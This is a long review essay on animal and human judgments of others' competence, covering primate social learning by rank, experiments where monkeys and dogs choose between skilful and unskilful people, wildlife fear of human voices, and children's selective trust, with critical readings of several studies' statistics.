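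In *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment*, Canteloup, Hoppitt and van de Waal (2020) put out eight boxes, each of which a monkey could open by lifting a lid or pulling a drawer. They trained none of the monkeys, and recorded which ones watched each opening and when each monkey first used each method. Across two groups, 29 of 40 monkeys opened a box.

To find out who had influenced whom, the researchers used *network-based diffusion analysis*, which compares the order in which animals learned a behavior with how often each had already seen others do it. If monkeys tend to learn lifting soon after seeing it often, they are probably learning from one another. Researchers can then test whether some observations affect learning more than others, for example whether seeing a higher-ranked animal lift the lid speeds up learning more than seeing a lower-ranked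 one do so.

The results suggest that monkeys learn more from animals that outrank them. Models in which monkeys learned only from higher-ranked animals received about 70% of the statistical support, and models with no rank effect received about 11%. The monkeys did not watch high-ranked animals more often, but each observation of one seems to have influenced them more. The estimates are rough, and the plausible ranges for learning from higher-ranked and lower-ranked animals overlap.

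High-ranked monkeys also opened more boxes, so a monkey that learned from them was learning from the most successful animals in view. This again makes the effects of rank and skill hard to separate, and the monkeys' history may make it harder. One of the two groups, called Noha, had taken part in Botting's experiment two years earlier. The first monkey in Noha to open one of the new boxes was its top-ranked female, Gene, and Botting and colleagues had trained a top-ranked female with the same name. If she was the same animal, as seems almost certain, her group had already seen her open dozens of similar boxes. The rank effect did not depend on her alone, however.

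Canteloup and colleagues offer a different explanation for the conflict. Two of Botting's three lower-ranked females stood near the middle of the female hierarchy and outranked many of the monkeys watching them, so a monkey that copied one of them could still have been copying a higher-ranked monkey. This objection is fair, but Botting's experiment still has the advantage of comparing equally competent females, and it found that the top female's rank gained her no extra followers overall.

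Canteloup and colleagues also mention an experiment that varied results more directly. Male vervets were more likely to copy whichever male model got the bigger reward, but females were not. So some vervets seem to respond to how much reward a technique brings.

### The best nutcrackers

Capuchins that crack nuts with stones differ in skill without any training from researchers. *Watching the best nutcrackers* (Ottoni, de Resende and Izar, 2005) studied a semi-free-ranging group of these South American monkeys. Younger and less able monkeys often watched others crack nuts and preferred to watch the more skilled ones. The researchers concluded that the watchers seemed to have some understanding of how skilled their groupmates were.

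The watchers had another motive, however, because nutcrackers often let them pick up scraps. A monkey that cracks more nuts leaves more scraps, so a youngster that only wanted food would also end up beside the best nutcrackers. Ottoni and his co-authors acknowledge that watching the best nutcrackers brought both more food and more chances to learn. As with the baboons and their peanuts, the same animal displays the skill and provides the benefit at the same time. Rank may also play a part, since Canteloup and colleagues cite evidence that capuchins more often watch older and higher-ranking nutcrackers. Separating the effect of skill from that of scraps would require comparing a good nutcracker that never left scraps with a poor one that left plenty.

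### When rank is a good guide

Rank is useful to a learner because it is easy to observe. An animal in a group sees every day who gives way to whom, but it may rarely see who is good at opening a new kind of fruit. So copying high-ranked animals can be sensible if rank and skill tend to go together.

High rank probably goes with success among female chimpanzees. Botting and colleagues point out that high-ranking females in the wild get better food and may have more surviving young as a result. A chimpanzee that copies one of them is therefore copying an animal that has done well. Among female vervets, rank does not always bring such advantages, and daughters inherit it from their mothers, so it reflects family more than ability. Female vervets also stay in the group where they were born, and those of every rank may know the area equally well. Botting and colleagues suggest that, for these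 reasons, rank would be a worse guide for vervets than for chimpanzees.

A high-ranked chimpanzee can be a poor model for a particular technique. In Kendal's experiment, 19 of 21 low- and middle-ranked chimpanzees first pushed the door in the direction they had seen most often, but only 7 of 12 high-ranked ones did. High-ranked chimpanzees also kept switching between directions for longer. They lost nothing by switching, because both directions worked, but it suggests that they learned less carefully. Kendal and colleagues propose that a dominant animal has less reason to learn well when it can take food from others.

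The best idea in the group may also come from an animal that few others copy. Horner and colleagues cite evidence that low-ranking chimpanzees make most innovations, perhaps because they need ways around competition with their superiors. Observers at Mahale, a research site in Tanzania, recorded 32 innovations in more than four decades, most of which never spread. Horner and colleagues think this is partly because chimpanzees prefer to copy prestigious models. But in a later experiment, which Botting and colleagues cite as a counterexample, chimpanzees readily copied low-ranking animals.

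High rank may attract imitators even where there is no skill to copy. *Biased cultural transmission of a social custom in chimpanzees* reports a bias toward copying dominant animals' handclasp styles, the ways two chimpanzees hold hands overhead while grooming. No style helps a chimpanzee open a box or crack a nut, so this preference is unlikely to reflect a judgment of competence. It may have more to do with fitting in or getting along with powerful companions.

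An infant's mother is another convenient guide because she is nearly always close by and has survived long enough to breed. But her knowledge can be out of date. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (Whiten and van de Waal, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers gave wild vervets pink and blue corn and made one color taste bitter, so that the adults learned to avoid it. Months later, when a new generation of infants was starting on solid food, the researchers offered both colors without the bitter additive. All 27 infants ate the color that their mothers ate. The other color no longer tasted bitter, but none of the infants could discover this while they all avoided it.

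### Does an animal need to think about who knows?

In *Who Knows?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2016) argues that animals can learn from the right individuals without thinking about who knows what. An animal's behavior may fit a rule such as "copy the most successful" even though the rule exists only in the researcher's head, just as planets follow the laws of motion without understanding them. People sometimes do know such a rule and act on it.

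Heyes attributes animals' choice of whom to copy to *associative learning*. An animal links a sight, sound or companion with what tends to follow, and the link strengthens or weakens as events confirm or contradict it. A monkey can learn which groupmate is worth watching in the same way it learns which tree has ripe fruit. If it has lately gained more by attending to females than to males, it will start to attend to females.

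Her most detailed example involves frog-eating bats. Researchers first trained bats to find food at a loudspeaker playing sound A. They then added a second loudspeaker, playing sound B, where food was always available. One group of bats still found food at A every time, while another found it there only half the time. Both groups had a companion that fed at B. When the bats later had to choose between the sounds, those with the unreliable supply at A preferred B, while those with the reliable supply stuck with A. The bats seemed to be following the rule "copy when dissatisfied".

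But when the researchers played B on its own, both sets of bats approached it equally often. The dissatisfied bats had apparently learned no more from their companions than the satisfied ones had. They chose B over A because they liked A less, after it had failed half the time. The bats' own experience of A was enough to explain their behavior, without assuming a rule about when to copy.

Heyes argues that associative learning lets animals adjust whom they copy. If young animals in a group started to find better food than their elders, the others could soon switch from copying the old to copying the young, whereas a fixed preference for age would keep them copying the old. The weakness of associative learning is that each animal depends mainly on its own recent experience. People can also pass on rules about whom to trust, including rules they could not have worked out alone, such as asking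 the boat builder with the largest fleet about boats and an expert on medicinal plants about an illness.

Her account fits most of the evidence from primates. Associative learning can produce a win-stay, lose-shift rule or a running average of each partner's success. It can draw a young capuchin to the nutcracker who leaves the most scraps, and a chimpanzee to the female who was always at the box when grapes appeared. Associative learning can also make high-ranked animals more interesting to watch or copy, if those animals usually have food.

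The choices chimpanzees make after watching others are the best answer to Heyes. To explain the cooperative result, an associative account has to assume that seeing an animal succeed is enough to make it attractive, and that this attraction carries over to tasks that look alike. Neither assumption is far-fetched, but each makes the account less simple, and it starts to look as if the chimpanzees are judging what the other animal can do.

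That reply is weakest for the competitive task, because the chimpanzees chose well only after competing. If they had picked the weaker opponent on the first attempt, after seeing it fail at something similar, their choice would have been much harder to explain by associative learning. Heyes herself lists as an open question whether nonhuman primates can represent which individuals have knowledge.

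## Monkeys and dogs judging which person is skillful

When animals judge members of their own group, it is hard to separate the effect of skill from the effects of rank, kinship and old friendships. Several research teams have avoided this problem by having people act skilled or unskilled. Usually, an animal watches two people try to open food containers. One always succeeds, while the other tries for about as long and always fails. The researchers then let the animal choose between the two people, or measure which one it looks at or approaches. Because the people are acting, they can swap roles from one animal to the next, so that any preference for a particular face or voice averages out.

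An animal that favors the successful person has, in a practical sense, recognized who is more likely to get a container open. But it may be responding only to outcomes, as the baboons may have done with their peanut provider.

### Choosing between people and choosing between carabiners

*Long-tailed macaques extract statistical information from repeated types of events* (Placì, Padberg and colleagues, 2019) used a version in which the less skillful person sometimes succeeded. A box of grapes stood on a table in front of two people. One held out a closed fist for the monkey to touch, then tried to open the box with a small tool. If she succeeded, she gave the monkey a grape. After several attempts, the other person took her turn. Then both held out their fists at the same time, and the monkey chose one by touching it. Each monkey made one such choice in each of twelve sessions.

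In one condition, the better person succeeded six times out of six and the other six times out of twelve. The monkeys chose the better person 63.9% of the time. Both people had handed over six grapes, so the monkeys weren't just choosing whoever had fed them more. In a second condition, the better person succeeded four times out of four and the other four times out of ten. The monkeys chose the better person 57.8% of the time, which was barely statistically significant.

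A person may succeed because she is good at the task or because her box is easy to open. To separate these explanations, Placì and her co-authors had both people try the same two boxes. When one person opened both boxes every time and the other opened each box two times in five, the monkeys chose the better person 59% of the time, whichever box was in front of her. When the boxes differed and the people did equally well, the monkeys chose the easier box 61.4% of the time. So the monkeys had a slight ability to tell whether success depended on the person or the box.

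The same team had already run a version of the experiment in which monkeys chose between objects instead of people. An experimenter held up two climbing carabiners of different colors, one at a time. Touching one brought a grape four times out of four, and touching the other brought a grape four times out of ten, the same rates as in the experiment with people. The monkeys chose the better carabiner about 70% of the time, and they improved over the sessions. Monkeys presumably don't attribute skill to carabiners, and if they can choose well between them by keeping track of how often each one brings a grape, they can choose between people in the same way.

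The monkeys also did worse with people than with carabiners, and did not improve from one session to the next. Placì and colleagues suggest that the longer, more complicated events may have been harder to learn from. They also suggest that monkeys may not see a person's ability to open a box as lasting. The monkeys would then have worked out who was better from scratch in each session, which would mean they could recognize competence but not track it.

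### Nineteen monkeys in Strasbourg

Hirel, Marziliano and colleagues (2026), in *Social evaluation of skilfulness in Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) and brown capuchins*, used the two-person design with ten Tonkean macaques, a socially tolerant species, and nine capuchins. *Choose your partner* (2025), an earlier experiment on cooperative tasks by Hirel and other co-authors, had found no sign that Tonkean macaques use information about the skills of individuals they have no direct experience with. The monkeys in the new experiment already knew both people. In eight preliminary trials, each person held out a raisin, and the monkey took one by touching a target in that person's other hand. If a monkey chose one person at least five times, the researchers gave that person the unskillful role, so that an existing preference could not be mistaken for an appreciation of skill.

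Each monkey then watched each person handle 24 transparent containers of raisins. The skillful person emptied her containers into a bowl, while the unskillful one struggled and failed. The monkey then chose eight times which person should try to open a container.

The 18 monkeys that finished the test chose the skillful person in 85 of 144 trials, or 59%. Hirel and her co-authors conclude that this did not differ from chance, but the test they report mainly checks whether choices changed over the eight trials, not whether the total was above half. If every choice were an independent coin flip, 85 or more out of 144 would occur only about 2% of the time. A few monkeys with strong habits could make that figure badly wrong, though, because their choices would not be independent. I don't think the data establish a preference, but they don't rule one out either.

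Many monkeys chose by side rather than by person. They picked whoever sat on the right in 65% of trials, and four monkeys did so at least seven times out of eight. Each person sat on each side equally often, so a monkey that always chose the right side got food half the time without paying attention to anyone.

The win-stay, lose-shift rule, which may explain the Ngamba Island chimpanzees' choices, fits the monkeys' choices less well. The monkeys kept the same person after 46 of 76 successes and switched after 27 of 50 failures, so about 58% of their choices fitted the rule, compared with 74% for the chimpanzees. The monkeys switched after 54% of failures and 39% of successes, a difference that is in the direction the rule predicts but was not statistically significant. Hirel and colleagues say that the monkeys did not switch more often after a failure than after a success. This is true of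 the number of switches, 27 against 30, but there were fewer failures than successes.

### A rise that chance would also produce

The experiment's most striking result is that the monkeys' choices changed after the demonstrations. In the preliminary trials, they chose the person who would later play the skillful role 34.7% of the time. After the demonstrations, they chose her 59% of the time. Under the statistical model, the probability of such a rise by chance was below one in a thousand. Hirel and her co-authors take this as evidence that the monkeys shifted their preference toward the skillful person.

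Much of the rise could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose the monkeys had no preference and chose by flipping a coin. In eight flips, one person will usually come out ahead by luck, and the rule then makes that person the unskillful one. The person who gets the skillful role is therefore whoever happened to lose, and her expected share of the preliminary choices is

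$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\frac{\min(k,\,8-k)}{2^8}\approx 0.36$$

That is very close to the 34.7% the researchers observed. In the next eight flips, her share would go back to 50% even if the monkey had not watched the demonstrations.

So about 14 points of the 24-point rise could come from how the researchers assigned the roles. Thirteen of the 18 monkeys chose the skillful person more often after the demonstrations, but about eleven would be expected to do so if they all chose at random. The remaining evidence is the same modest difference as before, between 59% and 50%.

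Seven of the 18 monkeys chose the skillful person at least six times out of eight, which does favor a real effect, since coin-flipping would produce only two or three such monkeys. Some of the seven may have learned from the demonstrations, but a monkey could also have preferred one person for other reasons. The researchers could have settled this by running another eight preliminary trials after they assigned the roles and before anyone opened a container. A real preference would have shown up again in those trials, unlike a lucky streak.

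The monkeys' looking behavior has a similar problem. The researchers measured how long the monkey looked at each person while both worked on containers at the same time, for 20 seconds once before the demonstrations and twice afterward.

| Test | Seconds looking at the skillful person | Seconds looking at the unskillful person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstrations | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| After the first set | 5.0 | 2.9 |
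| After the second set and the choices | 6.4 | 2.9 |

The monkeys looked longer at the skillful person in both later tests, but they had already looked slightly longer at her before she showed any skill. The gap widened because they looked less at the unskillful person, but a change of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.222). The monkeys also did not spend reliably more time near the skillful person.

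### Who gets the food

During the demonstrations, a third person fed the monkey some of the raisins whenever the skillful person had filled the bowl. After the unskillful person's turn, the monkey saw an empty bowl and got nothing. Hirel and her co-authors had the monkeys fed because they feared the animals would otherwise stop taking part, and they kept the skillful person from handing out the food herself. But a monkey could still learn that raisins follow one person's turn but not the other's. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this association from an impression of skill.

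In an earlier experiment, dogs got the same amount of food from the skillful person and the unskillful one. In *Who to ask for help?*, Piotti, Spooner and colleagues (2017) showed 32 pet dogs a frame holding three bottles, each with a piece of dry food inside. To release the food, a person had to turn the bottles over and pull out a divider. The skillful person did this, and the dog ate what fell out. The unskillful person made useless movements, then secretly dropped the same amount of food through a hole in her pocket.

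The dogs then found a piece of sausage under a metal basket that they couldn't move, with both people standing beside it. Dogs that can't reach food often look back and forth between it and a person, which researchers interpret as a request for help. The dogs didn't look at the skillful person sooner, longer or more often than at the unskillful one. Hirel and colleagues list this experiment among those in which dogs favored a skilled person, but Piotti and colleagues found no such preference.

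One of the published test statistics, −4.87, is almost certainly an error. It seems to show the opposite preference, with dogs looking first at the skillful person far less often than chance, but the median dog looked first at her in exactly half of its trials. The test gives a statistic of about this size when all 31 dogs in the analysis score below the number they are compared with. That would happen if someone recorded the dogs' scores as fractions, such as 0.5, and compared them with 50.

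The hidden pocket equalized the food but also removed much of the evidence of skill, so the result doesn't establish that the preference disappears once the food is equal. The dog saw each person handle the bottles and then saw food land on the floor. A dog that judged people by results would reasonably have rated them equally. To tell them apart, it would have had to notice that the unskillful person's bottles were still full. A fairer control would leave the failure visible and have a third person give the dog the same treat after every demonstration.

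Piotti and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which each of 48 dogs met only one woman, who either solved a puzzle toy or leaned over it and shrugged. In the later test, dogs that had met the solver looked at her for a median of 9.2 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for the shrugger, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. But the shrugger never tried to open the toy, so the dogs may have been responding to her unwillingness to help.

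### Female dogs and locked gates

The best-known positive result in dogs comes from *Female dogs evaluate levels of competence in humans* (2022), by Hitomi Chijiiwa and colleagues. Chijiiwa described the experiment to the science journalist Karen Hopkin in *Why Your Dog Might Think You're a Bonehead*. Sixty dogs watched two people try to open transparent containers. One person removed the lid with a couple of twists, while the other tried and gave up. The same thing happened with a second container. The researchers then gave each person a third container, which held a treat for some dogs and was empty for others. When there was a treat, female dogs were more likely to approach the competent person. Males weren't, and dogs that saw empty containers showed no preference.

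The preference's dependence on food makes sense if dogs use competence to decide whom to ask for something, since they have no reason to care who can open an empty jar. The sex difference is harder to interpret. Chijiiwa points to other experiments in which female dogs looked at their owners more than males did when faced with an unsolvable problem, or learned better from others. But if the 60 dogs were split about evenly by sex and by container, only about 15 females saw a treat, and an effect found only in such a small subgroup needs to be replicated.

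Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, used a more everyday skill, opening pet gates. A dog's owner sat behind a fence with two gates. One person opened both gates, and another rattled them but couldn't open them. Then these two people each stood with a hand on a different gate, and the owner called the dog. If the dog had worked out who could open gates, it should have gone to that person.

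The 20 dogs showed no preference for either person. The results were about three and a half times as likely if dogs choose at random as if they favor one of the two people. In a second experiment with 20 other dogs, both people could open one gate and neither could open the other, and the dogs didn't favor the working gate either. This makes the first result less informative about how dogs judge people, because the dogs may not have been following the demonstrations, or may have thought only about reaching their owners. The dogs also never got through a gate during the demonstrations, so they had no experience of benefiting from the competent person.

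Bastos and her co-authors suggest that the dogs in Chijiiwa's experiment may have shown *stimulus enhancement*, meaning that the opening of the jar drew their attention to that person or place. They note that several experiments on how dogs rate people found no effect once researchers controlled for this. The condition with empty containers provides some evidence against their suggestion, since a lid came off there too. But dogs that see no food may not bother to approach anyone, even if the opening drew their attention to one person.

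If only female dogs judge competence, Piotti's first experiment was poorly suited to detecting this ability, because 24 of its 32 dogs were male. The negative result of the first gate experiment is stronger evidence because 12 of its 20 dogs were female, though each dog chose only twice.

### Matching the person to the problem

Someone skilled at one task may be no use at another, so a good judge has to know what each expert is good at. Piotti and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Horn and others that comes close to testing this in dogs. One person could refill a food toy when it was empty, and another could unlock it when it was jammed. The dogs looked at both people equally whichever problem they faced, but differences in how long they stayed near each person suggested that the dogs might have told the two apart.

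Petró and others later replaced the people with inanimate machines. At first, the dogs looked more at the machine that suited the problem, but this preference faded over the trials. The researchers concluded that the dogs had probably linked each machine's action with the food's location. As with the carabiners, the animals did at least as well without a person whose skill they could judge.

### What an acted skill leaves untested

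In all these experiments, the animal could see whether the person had succeeded, and success usually meant food or a way to reach its owner. Recognizing success took no expertise, just as it takes none to tell whether an air conditioner has been repaired in Goldman's example. None of the animals had to judge a performance whose quality was hidden from them, as laypeople did when they watched surgeons on a simulator.

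Most of the animals also compared someone who always succeeded with someone who always failed. Only Placì's macaques compared people whose success rates were closer, and they chose the better person about 60% of the time. Nobody has shown that monkeys or dogs can distinguish someone who is good at opening boxes from someone who is very good at it.

Acting may also give the animal cues that real incompetence would not. Piotti's unskillful person said "I don't get it!" at the end of each failure, and the people at the gates cheered or groaned. An animal that preferred the successful person might just have preferred the happier one. Someone who is really bad at a task may sound cheerful, and if they don't know they are bad at it, they will sound as confident as an expert.

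The people also kept their roles throughout, so the animals never had to revise a judgment. Researchers could use the same equipment to test whether animals track changes in skill. The skillful and unskillful person would switch roles halfway through, and researchers would count how many demonstrations an animal needs before it changes its choice.

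## Wild animals judging how dangerous people are

Hunting is a form of competence, and the animals that people hunt have to judge it in people who are far more capable than they are. A deer cannot make a rifle or work out what one does. Unlike the animals that watched actors open boxes, it can die if it misjudges a person. But if it runs from everyone, it loses time it needs for feeding and drinking.

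Suppose a nearby person will kill the animal with probability $p$ if it stays, and that leaving removes the danger. If death would cost the animal $L$ and leaving costs it $c$, it should leave when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If death is a thousand times as bad for an animal as a missed drink, the animal should leave whenever the chance of death is above one in a thousand. So an animal that runs from a tourist may not have mistaken him for a hunter. Its flight suggests that the danger seemed high enough to avoid, but doesn't show how high it seemed.

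### Voices at the waterhole

South Africa's Greater Kruger National Park has one of the world's largest remaining lion populations, and lions there typically kill at waterholes. If animals fear people more than lions even there, the fear must be strong. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human “super predator” pervades the South African savanna*, put an automatic camera and loudspeaker at each of 21 waterholes for six weeks of the dry season. When an animal triggered the camera, the speaker, about ten meters away, played ten seconds of people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots, or bird calls as a harmless control.

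Over 4,238 trials, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole about 40% faster. Of the 19 species analyzed (one a pooled group of smaller carnivores), 18 either ran more often from people or left sooner. That count slightly overstates the pattern, because a species that responded no differently to people and lions would often meet one of the two criteria by chance. On each measure separately, 89% of species ran more often and 84% left sooner. The difference was statistically significant on at least one measure for nine species, including giraffes, leopards and rhinoceroses.

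Elephants ran more often when they heard lions than when they heard people, but not always away from the sound. Some bunched together and advanced, and some attacked the loudspeaker. When they heard people, they never did this, and they left the waterhole sooner. Zanette and her colleagues point out that adult elephants can fight off lions but not human hunters. The elephants' behavior fits this difference in danger, but they could have acquired the two responses separately, without comparing lions with people.

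The sounds of gunshots and barking dogs frightened the animals less than human voices did, and no more than the sounds of lions did. Zanette and colleagues conclude that animals recognize people as the real danger and treat the sounds of hunting as weaker signs of it. But the researchers played every sound at 60 decibels, roughly the loudness of conversation. At that volume, a voice would be close by and a gunshot far away, so the animals may have been responding to distance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether they understand guns.

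Experiments elsewhere have produced similar results. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* compares the Kruger result with experiments that used leopards, cougars, bears, dogs or wolves in place of lions. In the median result, animals were 2.1 times as likely to flee, or fled 2.1 times as fast, when they heard people. In *Wolves and their prey all fear the human "super predator"*, Kasper, Say-Sallaz and colleagues (2025) tested ten wolf packs in a Polish forest. The wolves ran from human voices 2.4 times as often as from bird calls, and the deer and wild boar they hunt ran 3.4 times as often.

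### Telling dangerous people from harmless ones

Near Amboseli National Park in Kenya, Maasai herders sometimes spear elephants, usually in disputes over water and grazing or after an elephant has killed someone. Kamba men, who mostly farm, rarely threaten elephants inside the park, and Maasai women take no part in the spearing. In *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues* (2014), McComb, Shannon and colleagues tested whether elephants could tell these groups apart by voice. They hid a loudspeaker 50 meters from a family group and played a recording of one person saying, in Maasai or Kamba, "Look, look over there, a group of elephants is coming." They did this 142 times with 47 families, waiting at least a week before testing the same family again.

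Elephant families were much more likely to sniff for the source of the voice after hearing Maasai men than after hearing Kamba men. They were also more likely to bunch together defensively, though the evidence for a difference in whether they bunched at all was borderline. They retreated more often from the voices of Maasai men than from those of Maasai women or boys. The elephants were seldom aggressive. They approached the source of the voice only once in 32 playbacks of Maasai men, though they had often responded to recordings of lions by mobbing.

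The researchers then altered the recordings so that men's voices had the pitch and resonance of women's, and the reverse. The elephants still reacted more strongly to the voices that were originally men's, so they must have been using some other feature, such as breathiness or intonation.

The elephants were distinguishing people by how likely those people were to attack, which is different from how well people hunt. A Kamba man with a spear might be just as deadly as a Maasai man if he attacked. An animal's risk from meeting a person is the chance that he tries to kill it multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he tries, and only the second is competence. Someone who attacks half the animals he meets and kills a tenth of those poses a 5% risk of death per meeting, and so does someone who attacks a tenth and kills half of those. An animal that knows only how often such meetings end in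 death can't tell which of them is the better hunter.

Elephants probably learn much of this from one another. McComb and colleagues suggest that the young follow the lead of the matriarch, the oldest female, and other experienced females. Families with older matriarchs bunched less intensely overall and may have been better at ignoring boys' voices. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* describes what may happen when a population loses such teachers. Amboseli elephants reacted more defensively to the calls of older, more dominant elephants than to those of younger ones, but elephants at Pilanesberg, a population disrupted by culling decades earlier, did not. That experiment used elephant calls rather than human voices, so it is only indirect evidence about how elephants learn to judge people.

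### Predators that prey have never met

Animals with no history with a predator may not respond to it at all. Biologists call this *prey naivety*. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic, 2015) describes it as an inability to recognize, avoid or escape an unfamiliar predator. It is common on islands, and Darwin called the weak defenses of island animals *island tameness*. According to *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*, an estimated 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have happened on islands, largely because island animals are vulnerable to hunters and introduced predators.

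Tameness can be an advantage when there are few predators. *From tameness to wariness* explains that defenses take time from feeding and mating, so they tend to fade once that loss outweighs the protection they provide. *How to behave when marooned* reports that, among fourteen species of kangaroos and their relatives, animals on Australian islands were less wary and spent more time foraging than those on the mainland.

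An animal that is tame around people may still fear the predators it knows. The marine iguanas of the Galápagos evolved for about 5 to 15 million years with little danger from ground predators. Zenth and Blumstein (2026) report in *Not just ‘super-predators’* that the iguanas barely react to people but do defend themselves against the Galápagos hawk.

Researchers often can't tell whether island animals inherit their tameness or just never learn to be afraid. *Genetics of behavioural evolution in giant mice from Gough Island* reports that few studies have shown a heritable component in island behavior, though the mice on that remote Atlantic island are one documented case. Not all island animals are tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* describes an experiment in which researchers chased lizards on seven islands and the nearby mainland. On the islands, 58% of the lizards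 escaped, compared with 14% on the mainland. One possible reason is that earlier scientists had collected too many specimens on the islands.

### Moose and returning wolves

When wolves and bears returned to places they had long been absent from, researchers could watch naive prey learn. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) compared moose around Yellowstone and in Scandinavia, where these predators were returning, with moose in Alaska, where they had never left. They exposed the moose to sounds such as wolf howls and to the scents of wolves and bears. According to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (2001), the team sometimes approached in a moose suit. Moose in predator-free areas were six times less likely to recognize the signs of a predator than Alaskan moose, which often stopped feeding or took up a defensive posture.

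Moose became vulnerable to predators after only 50 to 130 years without them. In Scandinavia, bears killed naive adult moose at disproportionately high rates. But near Yellowstone, mothers that had lost calves became five times more sensitive to wolf calls. Berger concluded that moose that lose even one calf may become as wary as Alaskan moose within one generation.

That is fast, but each of these mothers learned only after losing a calf, and an adult that a bear kills has no chance to learn. Wariness may not save many calves. In Alaska's Susitna River drainage, four in ten calves lived to their first birthday, compared with nine in ten at one Wyoming site, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Moose, Ravens and Memories of Sharp Teeth*.

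Later evidence from Scandinavia is less encouraging. *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation* reports that wolves there succeeded in more of their moose hunts than wolves in North America did. Even in territories that wolves had occupied for up to 21 years, the researchers found no sign that moose had changed their behavior in ways that reduced wolves' success. *Mobility of moose* suggests that moose probably hadn't adapted to wolves because human hunters had replaced wolves as the main cause of death. These findings are compatible with Berger's because a moose may recognize a wolf but respond in the wrong way. Berger measured whether mothers reacted to howls, while the later researchers measured whether wolves made the kill.

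A failure to react doesn't always mean that an animal is naive. In *Behavioral response of naïve and non-naïve deer to wolf urine*, wolf urine had no effect on red deer in the Netherlands, where there were no wolves, or in Poland, where the deer lived among wolves. The Polish deer presumably knew about wolves and relied on other signs.

### When people stop killing

Animals that track danger should relax when people stop hunting them, and many do. Zenth and Blumstein describe rock ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, that fly away when people are farther off during the hunting season than outside it. In Japan, where religious beliefs have long protected ptarmigan, the birds let people come close. Japanese sika deer avoid people where hunting is heavy, but approach them in Nara Deer Park, where people have protected deer for about 1,300 years and visitors feed them.

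*Are human super-predators always “super-scary” to wildlife?* (Gupta, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of three decades of research, which also found that animals were more watchful and fed less where people hunted or fished. Their responses to tourists and researchers were weaker and more variable. Some animals were less watchful near roads and settlements, perhaps because their predators avoid people.

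This seems to conflict with the playback experiments, in which recordings of calm conversation scared animals inside protected areas. But an animal that hears a recorded voice can tell only that a person is near, not what the person is doing, and people still kill some animals in many of these places. The wolves in Kasper's experiment were legally protected, yet poachers sometimes killed them. An animal that can't tell which people are dangerous, and could die if it guesses wrong, may do best to run from everyone.

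Animals can learn that a particular voice is harmless. In *Wolves respond differently to human cues as they expand into urban landscapes*, Lazzaroni, Brogi and colleagues (2026) played sounds to wild wolves in central Italy. The wolves showed fear in 81% of records after human voices and 39% after bird calls, so part of the reaction was probably to any sudden sound. Wolves in more urban areas were just as afraid of voices as other wolves, but fear declined with repeated exposure. *Elk and Deer Habituate to Stationary Deterrents in an Agricultural Landscape* reports that elk and deer also got used to devices that played voices, barking and predator calls. These animals may have learned that one spot with a noisy device was safe, rather than that people were safe.

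### Do animals fear past deaths or present skill?

Animals' fear of people may be a response to how many animals people have killed rather than a judgment of people's competence. The differences between hunted and protected populations fit this explanation well, as does the behavior of the moose mothers. But a record of deaths is also evidence of competence, the kind a patient would use to compare surgeons, so fear based on it may still be a good guide to danger.

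Fear doesn't simply follow recent deaths, either. In *Frightened of giants*, researchers played elephant calls to antelope and other grazing animals in reserves in Eswatini that had had no elephants for over a century. The animals were nearly as afraid of the calls as of a predator's, although elephants don't hunt them. It is unclear how closely fear in Kruger matched the local danger. Zanette and her co-authors cite global surveys that found people kill prey at much higher rates than other predators do, but they don't compare how many animals people and lions kill in the park.

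Deaths are also biased evidence of people's skill, because the most effective ways of killing may teach the survivors least. Surviving animals learn mostly from attacks that fail or that kill a companion nearby. When a hunter shoots a lone animal from a distance, no other animal sees it happen, and a snare makes no sound.

If animals kept farther from someone with a longer-range weapon before anyone had fired it at them, that would be evidence of a competence-based inference. The playback experiments don't test this. Their animals responded to cues that had gone along with danger, which can work even when no hunter is present. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) recognise human visual attention* recounts that Amboseli's elephants reacted more aggressively to red cloth of the kind Maasai wear than to white cloth, even with nobody wearing it. The same paper adds to evidence that Asian elephants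 notice which way a person's face and body are turned. That could help an elephant avoid being seen, but the elephant couldn't learn from it what the person is carrying or planning.

Relying on such cues works as long as people keep hunting in the same way. McComb told National Geographic, in *Elephants Hear Age, Gender, Ethnicity in Human Voices*, that elephants are good at living alongside people by avoiding dangerous situations, but can't adapt fast enough to a huge increase in poaching or to automatic weapons. A man's voice sounds the same whether he is carrying a spear or a rifle, so an elephant that has learned to keep a safe distance from spears can't tell from the voice that it now needs to stay farther away.

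## People judging people who know more than they do

Children depend on people who know far more than they do, and unlike an elephant or a monkey, a child can say whom she believes. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the *selective trust* experiment, which psychologists use to study whom children believe. A child watches two people name familiar objects. One names them all correctly, and the other gets them all wrong, perhaps calling a ball a shoe. The child then has to learn the name of an object she has never seen. *Development of strategic social information seeking* explains that the experimenter may let her choose which person to ask, or have both suggest a name and ask her which is right. Preschoolers tend to choose the person who was right before.

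Infants show some sensitivity to reliability. *The development of social learning* describes an experiment in which one face always looked toward the box where an animated animal would appear, while another looked toward the correct box only a quarter of the time. Eight-month-olds looked longer where the reliable face had looked. They may only have associated each face with what followed it, which is how Heyes explains most animal learning. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (2025) reports that by age three, children prefer to learn from people who have been accurate or who have relevant expertise, and that this preference is robust from age four.

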